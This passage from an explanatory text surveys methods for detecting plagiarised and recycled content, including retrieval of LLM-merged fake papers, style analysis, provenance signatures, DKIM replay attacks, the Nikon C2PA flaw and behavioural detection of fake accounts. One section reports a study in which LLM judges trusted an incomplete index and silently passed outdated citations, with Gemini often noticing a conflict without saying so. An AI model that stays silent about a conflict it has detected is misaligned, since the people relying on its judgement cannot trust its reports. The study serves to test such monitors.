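The 2026 workshop tested retrieval on a harder kind of disguised copy, a paper that a language model wrote by merging others. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagined someone who wants to produce realistic publications with little effort and without being detected. The organisers chose the sources for each fake from a public collection of scientific papers, picking ones that were similar enough to combine but not near-duplicates.

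A language model merged the abstracts of two papers, shortened the result and wrote a full paper around it. If there was a third source, the model merged it with the paper it had just written, and it did the same with any fourth source. The organisers used four models, from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The final test had 200 fake papers, 50 from each model, of which 32 had two sources, 122 had three and 46 had four. Programs had to find each paper's sources among 100,000 articles. Six teams sent in 26 submissions.

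The organisers used three main measures:

- *Recall@100* is the share of a fake's true sources that appear among the first 100 results.
- *Mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR, considers only the first true source in the list. A system gets 1 if that source is in first place, ½ if it is in second and ⅓ if it is in third.
- *nDCG@10* considers the first ten results. A system earns more for placing a true source near the top, and more for a source that contributed heavily to the fake. Dividing by the best possible total gives a score between 0 and 1.

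An nDCG@10 score can look respectable even when a system misses most of a fake's sources. In a fake with three sources, the last one merged had the most influence, so the organisers gave it a grade of 2 and the others 1. The measure converts a grade *g* into 2ᵍ − 1 points, which gives 3, 1 and 1, and divides the points at rank *i* by log₂(*i* + 1). A perfect ranking gets 3 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 4.13 points. A system that puts the main source first and misses the other two gets 3 points, so it scores 3 / 4.13, or 0.73. Most teams had a cluster of results at this value, which means that two of three sources went unfound.

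The table shows a selection of the systems, with two columns for a second, less controlled set of fakes.

| System | nDCG@10 | Recall@100 | MRR | nDCG@10, second set | MRR, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLP: sentence queries, BM25 and embeddings | 0.799 | 0.963 | 0.976 | not run | not run |
| FosuAI: paragraph queries, BM25 only | 0.626 | returned only 10 results | 0.935 | 0.699 | 0.774 |
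| ENGsTF: BM25 and E5 embeddings | 0.585 | 0.820 | 0.876 | 0.690 | 0.767 |
| Baseline: BM25 on the whole paper | 0.553 | 0.782 | 0.832 | 0.477 | 0.570 |
| Baseline: Linq embeddings | 0.391 | 0.726 | 0.699 | 0.450 | 0.558 |
| Baseline: matching numbers | 0.184 | 0.220 | 0.321 | 0.065 | 0.087 |

The winning system, from team JLP, returned an average of 96% of a fake's sources in its first 100 results. That leaves 100 articles to compare closely instead of 100,000. Plain BM25 also did surprisingly well. The organisers attributed this to the subject matter, since two-thirds of the sources were in physics, where specialised terms often survive heavy paraphrasing.

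### Why sentence queries won

JLP split each fake into sentences and used every sentence as a separate query, once with BM25 and once with embeddings. It then added up the results, so that matches to many sentences could count toward an article's score. Other teams also divided the text, but JLP had built 200 practice fakes and could use them to test how long each query should be. Single sentences worked better than longer passages of up to ten sentences, and better than the whole document.

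The organisers attribute this to a sentence's narrower topic, which helps to isolate the evidence for one source, and a single sentence is more likely to come from one source. A merged paper as a whole resembles a blend of its sources, and an independent article on the general subject may resemble that blend more than any real source does.

Guo and colleagues provide separate support for this. On the same 200 fakes, one embedding model's nDCG@10 was 0.448 when the queries were whole papers and 0.624 when they were sentences. With BM25, using sentences barely changed the top ten results but raised recall@100 from 0.74 to 0.86. The Linq embeddings, which had done worse than BM25 as a baseline, reached 0.743 when the researchers matched sentences with short sections of the articles. Linq's low score in the table therefore seems to come largely from comparing whole papers. These figures aren't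 exactly comparable with the official ones, because Guo and colleagues searched 86,822 articles.

### How favourable the test was

The organisers selected the 200 fakes from 1,000 attempts, of which 898 were usable. They removed the shorter ones and had two language models score the rest on how well each fake preserved searchable traces of its sources. A third model made the final choice, favouring papers whose sources were recoverable but not obvious. The results therefore apply to fakes that still contain such traces. Even after this selection, every system failed on one fake. It discussed digital health tools, while its supposed sources were about turning stories into video and about image recognition, so the model that wrote it had apparently made up the whole paper.

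To see what happens without such selection, the organisers made a second set. They gave GPT-OSS three papers and asked for a new one in a single step, with guidance on length but no check for surviving traces. This produced 543 fakes. Every system they ran had a lower MRR than on the first set. It fell from 0.832 to 0.570 for plain BM25 and from 0.935 to 0.774 for the FosuAI system. Several nDCG@10 scores rose, but all three sources had equal grades in this set, so the two columns measure slightly different things. The organisers considered MRR the better guide because they couldn't guarantee that every source had left a trace.

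JLP had not submitted its code, so nobody knows how the winning system would have done on the second set. The organisers also questioned whether a paper has been plagiarised at all if a model receives it with two others but leaves no trace of it in the text it writes.

The test also doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because all 200 documents in the final version were fakes. The plan that Bevendorff and colleagues published in February had included authentic papers, for which the right answer was "no source". A retrieval system always ranks some article first, even for an authentic paper, and these scores don't show whether the system could recognise that the article was irrelevant.

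### From a ranked list to a verdict

Deciding whether a likely source really is one requires a different comparison. Guo and colleagues measure how much easier a suspicious document becomes to predict once a language model has read the candidate source. A language model assigns a probability to each next word, or piece of a word, given the text before it. The researchers run the model over the document twice, once alone and once with the source placed in front. If *P* is the document and *S* the source, the gain is:

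*D* = log [ *p*(*P* given *S*) / *p*(*P*) ]

The total is the sum of each word's gain. If the model gives a word a probability of 0.1 without the source and 0.8 with it, that word contributes log 8, about 2.1. A word that was already easy to guess contributes little, even if it appears in the source. This corrects for a weakness of similarity scores, which can be high because two documents share the standard phrases of their field.

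To check that the gain came from reused material, the researchers took 300 pairs and replaced more and more of the relevant source text with unrelated news. The gain fell steadily on plagiarised passages and stayed near zero on newly written ones.

On pairs from the 2025 workshop, the method caught 97% of the plagiarised papers and flagged 20% of the honest ones. Embedding similarity caught 95% of the plagiarised papers but flagged 66% of the honest ones. The researchers also tried a small language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, as a judge, and it labelled nearly every pair plagiarised. The method's 20% false-alarm rate is still far too high for automatic rejection when most papers are honest.

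Guo and colleagues also tested pairs of news articles about the same event. They treated these pairs as honest, although reporters sometimes share material. BM25 flagged 71% of them, and a test based on the average gain per word flagged 63%. A version that used how the gains were spread over the document, trained on similar news pairs, flagged only 2 of 1,600 (0.125%). This shows that the method can learn to discount a shared topic. However, the low rate was measured only for that version on news articles, so it should not be combined with the 97% catch rate, which came from a different version tested on scientific papers.

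### Tracing the author instead

All these methods need the source to be in a collection. A second kind of attribution tries to identify who wrote the text, and can work without the source.

*Authorship verification* compares a submission with texts that the supposed author is known to have written. Older programs counted features such as common words, punctuation and sentence length. Newer ones use a neural network trained on texts by many people, so that two texts by the same person get similar embeddings even on different topics. The program then measures how close the new text is to the known ones and uses a threshold to decide whether they share an author. If an essay is very different from a student's earlier work, a teacher may have reason to ask about it, even if it was copied from a private essay that no search could find.

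The method depends on a reliable sample of earlier writing. A new student or a new account has none, and an invented persona like Skye may have posted nothing but copied material. A verifier would then match the latest stolen joke to the earlier ones, at least if they came from the same comedian. A mismatch shows only that the text is unlike the sample, not who wrote it.

*Style-shift detection* looks for places within one document where the author seems to change. PAN's *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* calls it the only way to detect plagiarism when there are no texts to compare with. It suits an essay with a few borrowed paragraphs, or a genuine text with a payload in different wording. A text copied whole has no shift, because one person wrote all of it, and a paper that a language model has rewritten from start to finish may not have one either.

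In *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025*, Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues (2025) joined sentences from Reddit posts into documents and asked programs to decide, for each pair of neighbouring sentences, whether the author had changed. They reported F1, a score that is high only when precision and recall are both high, averaged over "change" and "no change". Always answering "no change" scored about 0.45. The best programs reached 0.959 when topics changed along with authors, 0.825 when topics were more uniform, and 0.830 when all sentences were on one topic and similar in style.

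Some of that success may not have come from style. *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings* (Sung, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several systems on the 2026 data, which came from fan fiction (stories that reuse other writers' characters). Despite having much more training material, the best system scored only 0.718 on the medium set and 0.769 on the hard one. It scored 1.000 on the easy set, where topics revealed the answer. The researchers suspect that the 2025 programs had learned to recognise transition words in the Reddit data. Their own scores are probably a little too high, because they chose the decision threshold using the same documents on which they report results.

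Scores also varied by genre. In a further test by Sung and colleagues, one model scored 0.913 on posts from science and technology forums but 0.609 on written instructions, where a standard format leaves writers little room for a personal style. They found that training for authorship verification helped, raising one language model's score on the medium fan-fiction set from 0.613 to 0.682.

All these documents are artificial mixtures of sentences by different people. Sung and colleagues point out that the datasets don't reflect how co-authors edit each other's work to make a text smooth. An F1 score also doesn't measure how often a program would wrongly flag an honest writer. That risk grows with the length of the essay, just as the risk of a false alarm grows with the length of a message when a filter scores it in segments.

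An honest writer's style may vary within a text because they wrote parts of it months apart, quoted a source, followed an editor's advice or let a language model correct their grammar. A change of subject can also make a classifier less accurate. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026) reports on a program for a related task, distinguishing human-written from AI-written solutions to problems. The program was trained only on mathematics and scored 0.97 on similar material, but it scored 0.69 on a test that was mostly about business, finance and coding. An operator who has tested a style detector only on familiar material may badly underestimate its errors.

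### Logs of the writing process

Some writing software records when each insertion and deletion was made. This log can help distinguish composing a text from copying one. People who compose tend to pause before a new idea, delete half a sentence, and go back to change an earlier paragraph. People who copy from a page or a second screen tend to type steadily from beginning to end and correct little except typos. Pasted text shows up as one large insertion. A program can learn to distinguish the two kinds of writing from examples of each, using features such as the length of pauses and the share of characters deleted.

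A log of the writing process can raise doubts about a text copied in full, even if the text is good, consistent in style and absent from every collection. Checking the log does not require the original or earlier work by the same person. But someone has to record the log during the writing, so it cannot help with a text that arrives as a finished file.

A keystroke log also records only how the words reached the screen. A student who drafts by hand and types up the result is transcribing their own work. Dictation and typing by someone with a motor disability produce other patterns. Someone who rewords a published essay while typing will pause and revise much like someone composing original text. Software can also forge keystroke timing, particularly if the writer controls the computer that keeps the log.

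### Sources out of reach

Source retrieval can find only what is in the collection. The 2026 workshop guaranteed that its collection contained every source, which no real operator can do. If a collection held only half of the sources, even a system that found 96.3% of those would find about 48% of the total. Many originals are in places that no monitor searches, such as private essays, a company's internal code, or a routine that a comedian has performed only in clubs. Even public material is missing until someone adds it. Meta's tool checks only for videos that creators have enrolled, and new work is most vulnerable before it is enrolled.

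Translation also makes text harder to trace. If an avatar performed one of Salima Passon's French sketches in English, the two scripts would share little except names and numbers. Winnowing would find nothing and BM25 very little. Multilingual embeddings can place a translation close to its original, but that has to be tested for each language pair, and Guo and colleagues evaluated their method mainly on English.

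A larger collection fills some of these gaps, but a submission is more likely to resemble something by chance when the monitor compares it with a hundred million items instead of a hundred thousand. Novelty checks for AI-written research proposals have the same problem, since almost any proposal resembles some earlier work.

A match also doesn't show who copied whom. Guo and colleagues' formula gives different values for the two directions, but they warn that a positive gain doesn't prove one document came from the other. Two authors may have used a third source, or the supposed copyist may have written first. If Skye's video entered a collection before Jasunas's recording did, a monitor that relied on the order of arrival would flag Jasunas as the copyist.

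## The case for keeping records of origin

Supporters of provenance want an item's origin recorded when it is made, while its maker knows the facts, so that monitors don't have to guess later who copied whom. If Julia Jasunas's camera had made a signed and dated record when she filmed her routine, Instagram would not need to infer from two matching transcripts which came first.

Nikon launched its Authenticity Service in August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Canon (2026) presented a similar system for news organisations as a response to advances in generative AI. A picture editor often can't tell from the pixels whether a photograph sent by a stranger was taken with a camera. This gets harder as image generators improve, but checking a signature doesn't. Checking a signature also requires no collection of earlier photographs, and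 it gives a yes or no answer instead of a similarity score.

### Hashes and signatures

Unlike winnowing, a provenance system usually hashes the whole item, so that any change shows up. It uses a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits. Changing a single comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

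To sign an item *x*, the signer needs a pair of keys, one private and one public. The signer computes

σ = Sign(private key, H(*x*))

where H(*x*) is the hash and σ is the signature. Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(*x*), σ), which returns yes or no. A yes means that someone with the private key signed exactly this data. It does not mean that the data are true. The person checking also needs a reliable way to find out whose key it is, and email, photography and software each handle this differently.

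### Three systems and what they sign

**DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is the standard way to sign email. The sending mail system signs a hash of the message body and selected header fields, such as the "From" line. It publishes the public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of domain names. *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (Chuang, Crocker and colleagues, 2023) describes the signature as a way for a domain to claim "some responsibility" for a message. The signer may be the author's employer, a mail provider or a bulk-mail company, which often signs with both its customer's domain and its own.

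A valid DKIM signature shows that a system with the domain's key handled the message and that nobody has since changed the signed parts. It doesn't identify who wrote the message, or show that the text is honest or that the sender meant it for the person who received it. Receiving services still find it useful because they can build a reputation for each domain from the mail it has signed.

**C2PA**, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, publishes the standard behind Content Credentials for images, video and other media. A camera, editing program or AI generator signs a *manifest* and attaches it to the file. The manifest contains statements about how the device or program made the file, and a hash that ties the manifest to the file's contents. According to C2PA, a certificate authority on the coalition's Trust List provides the signing certificate, and trusted timestamps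 help establish when the manifest was signed. Photographers using Nikon's Z6III can record the camera, the shooting date and time, and their name.

A valid manifest doesn't show that a photograph's caption is accurate or that the scene was what it appears to be. If someone photographs a printed picture, the camera can correctly record that it took a photograph. Anyone can also delete the manifest, which leaves an ordinary image with no record of its origin.

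SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry framework for recording how software was built. Most users download a finished program and can't see whether it matches the published source code. An SLSA build record contains the hash of the finished file, the source repository and version, the build platform and the settings. At the higher levels, the build platform rather than the programmer creates and signs this record, and it keeps the signing key out of reach of the project's build scripts.

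Many projects sign with Sigstore, an open-source service that saves programmers from guarding a private key for years. It issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, to an automated build job or to someone who has logged in through an identity provider. It then records the signature in a public log, where developers can look for signatures in their name that they did not make.

A valid build record can reveal that someone tampered with a package after the build, but it doesn't show that the source code is safe or original. If someone copies another programmer's project into their own account and builds it there, the record will correctly list the copy as the source.

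### Replaying a signed email

The main objection to provenance is that a signature shows that an item is genuine and unaltered, and recycled content is both. If *y* is an exact copy of *x*, then H(*y*) = H(*x*), so the signature on *x* is also valid for *y*. The signature stays valid regardless of who presents the item, to whom, or when. Quality scores have the same weakness when the whole item is copied.

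When engineers developed DKIM, they regarded replay as a hypothetical concern. By 2023, Chuang and colleagues considered it commonplace. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker opens or takes over an account with a mail provider that has a good reputation.
2. The attacker sends one spam message from that account to a mailbox they also control.
3. The provider signs the message, as it does for all its customers.
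4. The attacker takes the signed copy from the mailbox and sends it to thousands or millions of other people.
5. The receiving service finds the signature valid and gives the message the benefit of the provider's reputation.

This works because an email has two sets of addresses, like a letter in an envelope. The reader sees the "To" line, which is part of the letter, but mail servers use a separate envelope address to deliver the message. A DKIM signature can cover the "To" line but not the envelope. Legitimate blind copies, mailing lists and automatic forwarding also depend on this separation, because they deliver messages to people whom the "To" line does not name.

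As a result, a single replayed message looks the same as some legitimate ones. Another check, the Sender Policy Framework, compares the sending server with a list that the domain's owner publishes. Failing this check doesn't prove that a message was replayed, since honestly forwarded messages usually fail it too.

Replay harms the provider's other customers as well as the people who receive the spam. At first, the provider's good reputation makes a filter more likely to let the spam through, so the filter's catch rate falls. Once enough spam has arrived, the filter lowers the provider's reputation and starts sending other customers' ordinary mail to the spam folder, so the false-alarm rate rises. The payload is never hidden, so a content monitor could still find it.

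A phishing email in April 2025 showed how convincing a replayed message can be. *Fake Google Security Alert Hides a Phishing Scam* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the attackers exploited OAuth, a standard that lets other applications connect to a Google account without the user's password. They got Google to generate a real security alert containing their text, then passed it on. The developer Nick Johnson received a copy and reported it.

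The alert came from Google's usual address, no-reply@accounts.google.com, and had a valid accounts.google.com signature. Google had in fact signed and sent it, but to the attackers. Tom's Guide's *Gmail scam alert* pointed out that it reached Johnson through privateemail.com. Gmail displayed it without a warning, in the same conversation as his legitimate security alerts. Its link led to a fake support page on sites.google.com, where Google hosts pages that users make. By 20 April Google had confirmed that it was working on a fix.

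### Recording the recipient and each hop

Chuang and colleagues considered five remedies for replay and found a drawback in each.

| Remedy | Benefit | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Include the envelope recipient in the signature | The signature fails if someone sends the message to another address | Honest forwarding also changes the recipient |
| Count how often the same signature arrives | A large mail service can notice thousands of copies | Mailing lists produce many copies too |
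| Remove signatures on delivery | The person who receives a message cannot replay it with a valid signature | An attacker can use a mail service that leaves signatures in place |
| Make signatures or keys expire sooner | The attacker has less time | Attackers act quickly, and honest mail needs some time to arrive |
| Add a signature at each hop that names the next domain | The receiver can see that a message has left its intended path | Every mail system on the path has to take part |

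They were especially pessimistic about signing every hop. They called the time needed to change all the world's mail systems "essentially infinite" and recommended the method only for settings with a strong reason to adopt it. According to its document history, the draft *DKIM Replay Problem Statement* (2023) lapsed in January 2024, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, closed the working group responsible for it.

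A working group has since taken up signing at each hop after all. In *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026) propose a chain of numbered signatures. The originating system records the envelope sender, the envelope recipient and the time, and signs them along with hashes of the message. A system that forwards the message normally adds its own signature with the new addresses. If it changes the text, as mailing lists often do, it also includes instructions for undoing the change, so the receiver can still check the original.

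The receiving system compares the recipient in the latest signature with the address it is about to deliver the message to. It also checks that the domain that forwarded the message at each hop matches a domain that received it at the hop before.

Under these rules, Google's signature on the 2025 alert would have named the attackers' mailbox as the recipient. If the attackers had sent the alert to Johnson with only that signature, the check would have failed. To make the chain valid, they would have needed to add a signature from the domain where they received the alert. Johnson's mail service could then have judged the message by that domain's reputation as well as Google's.

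DKIM2 still permits forwarding, so a replayed message with a complete chain can pass every check. Clayton and colleagues therefore combine the chain with counting. A system that receives one message and sends it to several addresses must add an "exploded" flag to its signature. If a large mail service sees the same original arrive many times through an intermediary without this flag, it can reasonably suspect a replay. If the flag is there, the service can identify which system made the copies and judge whether that system would be expected to make them.

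Counting copies does not help a small service that receives only one. Several people may also forward the same newsletter to one service, although Clayton and colleagues expect attacks to be easy to distinguish because their volume is much larger.

The 1 November 2026 version of DKIM2 was still a working-group draft, not an approved standard. *DKIM2 Best Practices* (Herr, 2026), a companion guide for operators, was also still being drafted. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) had proposed retiring ARC, an earlier system for recording what happens to forwarded mail, and using its lessons in DKIM2. ARC had the same replay problem as DKIM. The software company Stalwart described its mail server as the first to support DKIM2, but the server implemented an earlier draft.

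Even universal adoption would miss some phishing. *Attackers abuse legitimate platforms to deliver phishing emails that pass authentication checks* (Zorz, 2026) describes phishing that arrives as order confirmations, sign-up notices and bounce messages. If a platform sends such a notice straight to the victim, the recipient in the signature is correct and there is no replay to detect.

### How to make a record fresh

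DKIM2 applies a more general remedy. Instead of signing only H(*x*), the hash of an item *x*, the signer signs a hash of *x* together with details that would be wrong on any other occasion, such as a time, a one-time challenge or a purpose.

If items carry timestamps, the monitor can reject any that are older than a set limit. DKIM2 sets the limit at 14 days. It also rejects signatures dated more than a day in the future, a margin that allows for inaccurate clocks. An attacker can still replay an item within the limit, and a spammer may need only a few hours. A shorter limit gives attackers less time but rejects more legitimate items that arrive late.

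A **one-time challenge** avoids this problem. The monitor picks a random number and sends it to the signer, who signs it together with the item. An old signature is useless because it contains a different number. Payment terminals use this method to check that a bank card's chip is present and that nobody is replaying an earlier response. But the monitor has to contact the signer before the item is signed, so a challenge can't help with a photograph from last week or an unexpected email.

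**Binding to a purpose** means including the intended recipient, account or use in the signed data. A payment order can name the payee and include a serial number. The bank records the numbers it has processed and refuses to pay the same order twice. A sick note that names the employee and the dates of the illness works similarly if the employer checks the name and dates.

These methods show that a file or message is new, but not that its ideas or words are. The Aylen Skye video was a new file, so its record could have included a correct date and even a challenge from Instagram, although the joke was Jasunas's.

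Once attribution had linked the script to Jasunas's recording, a trusted timestamp could show which came first. It wouldn't prove that she wrote the joke, because anyone can get a timestamp for someone else's words.

### The Nikon certificates

Freshness also doesn't help if the record was false from the start. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw in the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several images into one. The photographer Adam Horshack had used this mode to get a valid signature on a picture from a camera without C2PA.

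Horshack later got his Z6III to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that the signed file was an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen. The cryptography worked correctly, because a certified camera had signed the file and nobody had changed it afterwards, but the camera had never taken the picture.

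Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch. It told users that the credentials on their images were no longer valid as proof of provenance, so honest photographers lost their proof along with Horshack. C2PA's timestamps let an issuer revoke some signatures and keep the rest valid, for example by revoking only those made after a thief stole a key. That wouldn't have helped Nikon's early users, because the flaw had been there since the launch.

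The revocation also had limited effect. Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next synchronised it with Nikon's cloud service. The available validation tools didn't check for revocation by default, so they continued to accept the pug image. When Horshack forced them to check, they correctly rejected his images. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source validator, to make this check the default, a change Nikon couldn't make itself.

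### What happens when a record has gaps

A monitor that checks a list of revoked or outdated items depends on that list being complete. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied this problem using documents that had since been replaced by newer ones. A replaced regulation or standard is genuine and may be well written, but it no longer applies.

The researchers used IETF technical standards because the IETF keeps an exact index of which standard replaced which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an answer that cited the old document as if it were still in force. They also wrote correct answers to see whether the judges would wrongly object. These cited the new document, the old one for a date before its replacement, or an older document that a later one had updated but not replaced.

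Each LLM judge was given the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed sentences that revealed the replacement, so the judge usually had to infer it. They counted an error as caught only if the judge cited the replacement as its reason for objecting.

When the researchers also gave the judges the correct entry from the index, three caught all 48 outdated citations and the fourth caught 47. A simple lookup with no language model would have caught all 48. The index also reduced false alarms on the 48 documents that later ones had only updated. From the texts alone, each judge wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of these. With the index, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged four and the others flagged none.

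Shah and colleagues then deleted half the replacements from the index, so it listed 24 outdated documents as in force. They also tried different ways of presenting the damaged index. The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Index entry "in force" | "No replacement recorded" | Entry labelled as an unverified note | Warning that the index is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
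| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged index than with no index. Most misses came without comment, including all 23 of Gemini's. The entry "no replacement recorded" was literally true but almost as harmful as the false one.

With a warning, every judge except Gemma regained most of the catches it had lost, but the false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5 again flagged 8 of the documents that had merely been updated and Gemini flagged 6, the same numbers as when they were given only the texts. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the index to relying on the texts, when weighing the two against each other would have been better.

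Shah and colleagues could not say why the judges followed the index. Trusting an official-looking index is reasonable if nothing suggests that it is incomplete. In a further test, the judges could report a conflict between the index and the texts. Gemini reported one for 14 of the 24 errors, so it had often detected the problem without mentioning it. The other three judges rarely or never reported a conflict.

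With only 24 errors per judge, differences between the judges may be due to chance. The overall drop is less likely to be, because it recurred for all four when the researchers deleted a different random half of the index, although the two halves overlapped. The collection was also fairly easy, since a new internet standard often repeats much of the old one's title and abstract, whereas a contract amendment may look nothing like the contract it changes. An operator who tests a judge only with a complete record will learn little about what it does when entries are missing.

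Much honest content has no record of origin. DKIM is widely used, but photographs get C2PA records only as people buy and set up equipment that supports it. Canon's system, for example, started in May 2026 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and was designed for two camera models, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II. A photograph may also lose its record when someone takes a screenshot of it or a website strips the metadata from the file.

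A monitor can conclude little from a missing record of origin when most honest photographs lack one. If only 5% of honest photographs arrive with a valid record, a monitor that rejects everything else will reject the other 95%. If it accepts photographs without a record, someone who recycles an image can delete its record before submitting it. A company that controls its own build system, however, can require a record for every program it installs, so a missing record becomes a good reason to reject a program.

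## The case for watching behaviour

The jokes on the Tiffany Sloane account were good enough to satisfy any content monitor, but the account behaved oddly. It posted about five videos a day and had blocked a comic whose routine it was performing. People who favour behavioural context want monitors to act on facts like these, which don't depend on the quality of the stolen jokes.

### Deception about who is behind an account

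Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy applies this idea to networks of accounts. It forbids running networks of false accounts, pages or groups to deceive users about who runs them or to escape enforcement of other rules. Meta reserves the term *coordinated inauthentic behaviour* for sophisticated cases, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. The policy applies "agnostic of content or ideology", so a network can break it even if it posts only true statements or jokes. Meta removes the accounts directly involved but may leave up real communities that the operators targeted or joined.

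If one operator ran Skye, Sloane and the accounts that followed each other, Meta could perhaps have removed them all without deciding who owned the jokes. A lone account with an AI label would be a harder case. An older version of the policy also prohibited misleading people about "the source or origin of content", which seems closer to Jasunas's complaint, but the current version omits those words.

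Gleicher, who led Facebook's work on security policy, reported in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that the company had taken down more than 50 coordinated networks in a year. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020), Gleicher acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour and said that the company also acted against lesser deceptions.

François (2019), in *Actors, Behaviors, Content*, distinguishes this approach from others by dividing online disinformation into three parts. *Manipulative actors* are people who knowingly deceive and hide who they are, such as intelligence officers using an invented persona. *Deceptive behaviour* is the use of techniques that make a few people appear to be many, such as automated accounts or paid commenters. *Harmful content* is what the posts contain, such as false medical advice. Any user can see the content,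 but the platform sees far more of the behaviour than anyone else. François thought this was probably why regulators had concentrated on content.

In March 2019, for example, Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". A later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in wheelchairs among the posts, so reading them might have exposed part of the network. Recycled content may contain nothing harmful, and the operator is usually unknown, so behaviour may be the only one of François's three parts that a monitor can use.

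### How SynchroTrap compares accounts

*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook used on its own site and on Instagram. SynchroTrap looks for accounts that keep doing the same thing at about the same time, and it doesn't read their posts.

The idea came from watching real attacks. In one, 450 accounts uploaded photographs advertising diet pills. Over a week, they switched among a small set of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. By comparison, 450 ordinary accounts chosen at random uploaded photographs at scattered times from many more addresses.

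Cao and colleagues suggest an economic reason for the difference. Attackers pay for their machines and can use them only for a limited time, so they run many accounts over a few connections. Their customers order a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline, so the attackers have to make many accounts act on the same target within days.

SynchroTrap records three facts about each action: the account, the time *T* and a "constraint object" *C*. Depending on the attack, *C* is either the target, such as a page that the account liked, or the IP address that the action came from. Actions by accounts *i* and *j* match if they have the same object and happen close together:

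*C*ᵢ = *C*ⱼ and |*T*ᵢ − *T*ⱼ| ≤ *T*ₛᵢₘ

Here *T*ₛᵢₘ is the longest gap allowed, for example one hour. The system then calculates how similar the two accounts were over a longer period, such as a week:

Sim(*i*, *j*) = *M* / (*n*ᵢ + *n*ⱼ − *M*)

*M* is the number of matched actions, and *n*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ are the numbers of actions by each account. This is the Jaccard similarity, the size of the overlap between two sets divided by the size of their union. It is 1 if every action matches and 0 if none does.

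Suppose three Instagram accounts each follow four people in a week, and the longest gap allowed is one hour.

| Person followed | Account A | Account B | Account C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Monday 09:00 | Monday 09:30 | Tuesday 18:00 |
| Q | Monday 09:10 | Monday 09:35 | Monday 09:50 |
| R | Wednesday 14:00 | Wednesday 14:20 | – |
| Others | one | one | two |

If the accounts' other choices all differ, A and B match on P, Q and R, so their similarity is 3 / (4 + 4 − 3), or 0.6. C followed both P and Q, but only its follow of Q came within an hour of the others, so its similarity to each of A and B is 1 / (4 + 4 − 1), or 0.14. With a threshold of 0.5, the system links A and B to each other but links neither of them to C.

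After comparing the accounts, SynchroTrap groups all those connected by a chain of links into one cluster. A fourth account that resembled B but not A would still end up in a cluster with both. Facebook's security team then discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts, because almost every account in the larger clusters turned out to be malicious. C's one coincidence would not have mattered, and neither would a pair of friends who do everything together.

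The system compared only accounts that shared a target or an IP address, because comparing every pair among Facebook's more than 600 million daily users would have been impossible. It still took hours to process each day's data and up to about 15 more hours to produce a weekly total, so it was too slow to stop a post before anyone saw it.

### What SynchroTrap found

In August 2013 SynchroTrap uncovered 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff inspected random samples to estimate the system's precision.

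| What the accounts did together | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Followed Instagram accounts | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installed apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploaded photographs | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logged in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

If the samples were representative, the system wrongly flagged about 9,000 accounts, which is very few for a site of Facebook's size. Facebook's other methods had found only about 253,000 of the two million, but the company had no earlier system dedicated to app installs or photo uploads.

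These results don't include a catch rate, because nobody knew the total number of malicious accounts. By design, SynchroTrap missed campaigns of fewer than 200 accounts. It could also miss accounts that acted only in one short burst, which Facebook left to detectors of sudden changes in activity.

### Content and behaviour on the same reviews

Results like these don't show whether reading the posts would have worked as well. *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?* (Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2013) compared text and behaviour as evidence on the same set of reviews. Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, moves suspicious reviews to a separate list that anyone can read. The researchers collected about 64,000 reviews of 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in the Chicago area. Yelp had filtered roughly 14% of them. The researchers trained classifiers to tell filtered reviews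 from the rest, using equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right half the time.

A classifier that used words and pairs of words was right 67.8% of the time on restaurant reviews and 64.4% on hotel reviews. Adding grammatical patterns made little difference. Classifiers that used reviewers' abnormal behaviour reached 86%.

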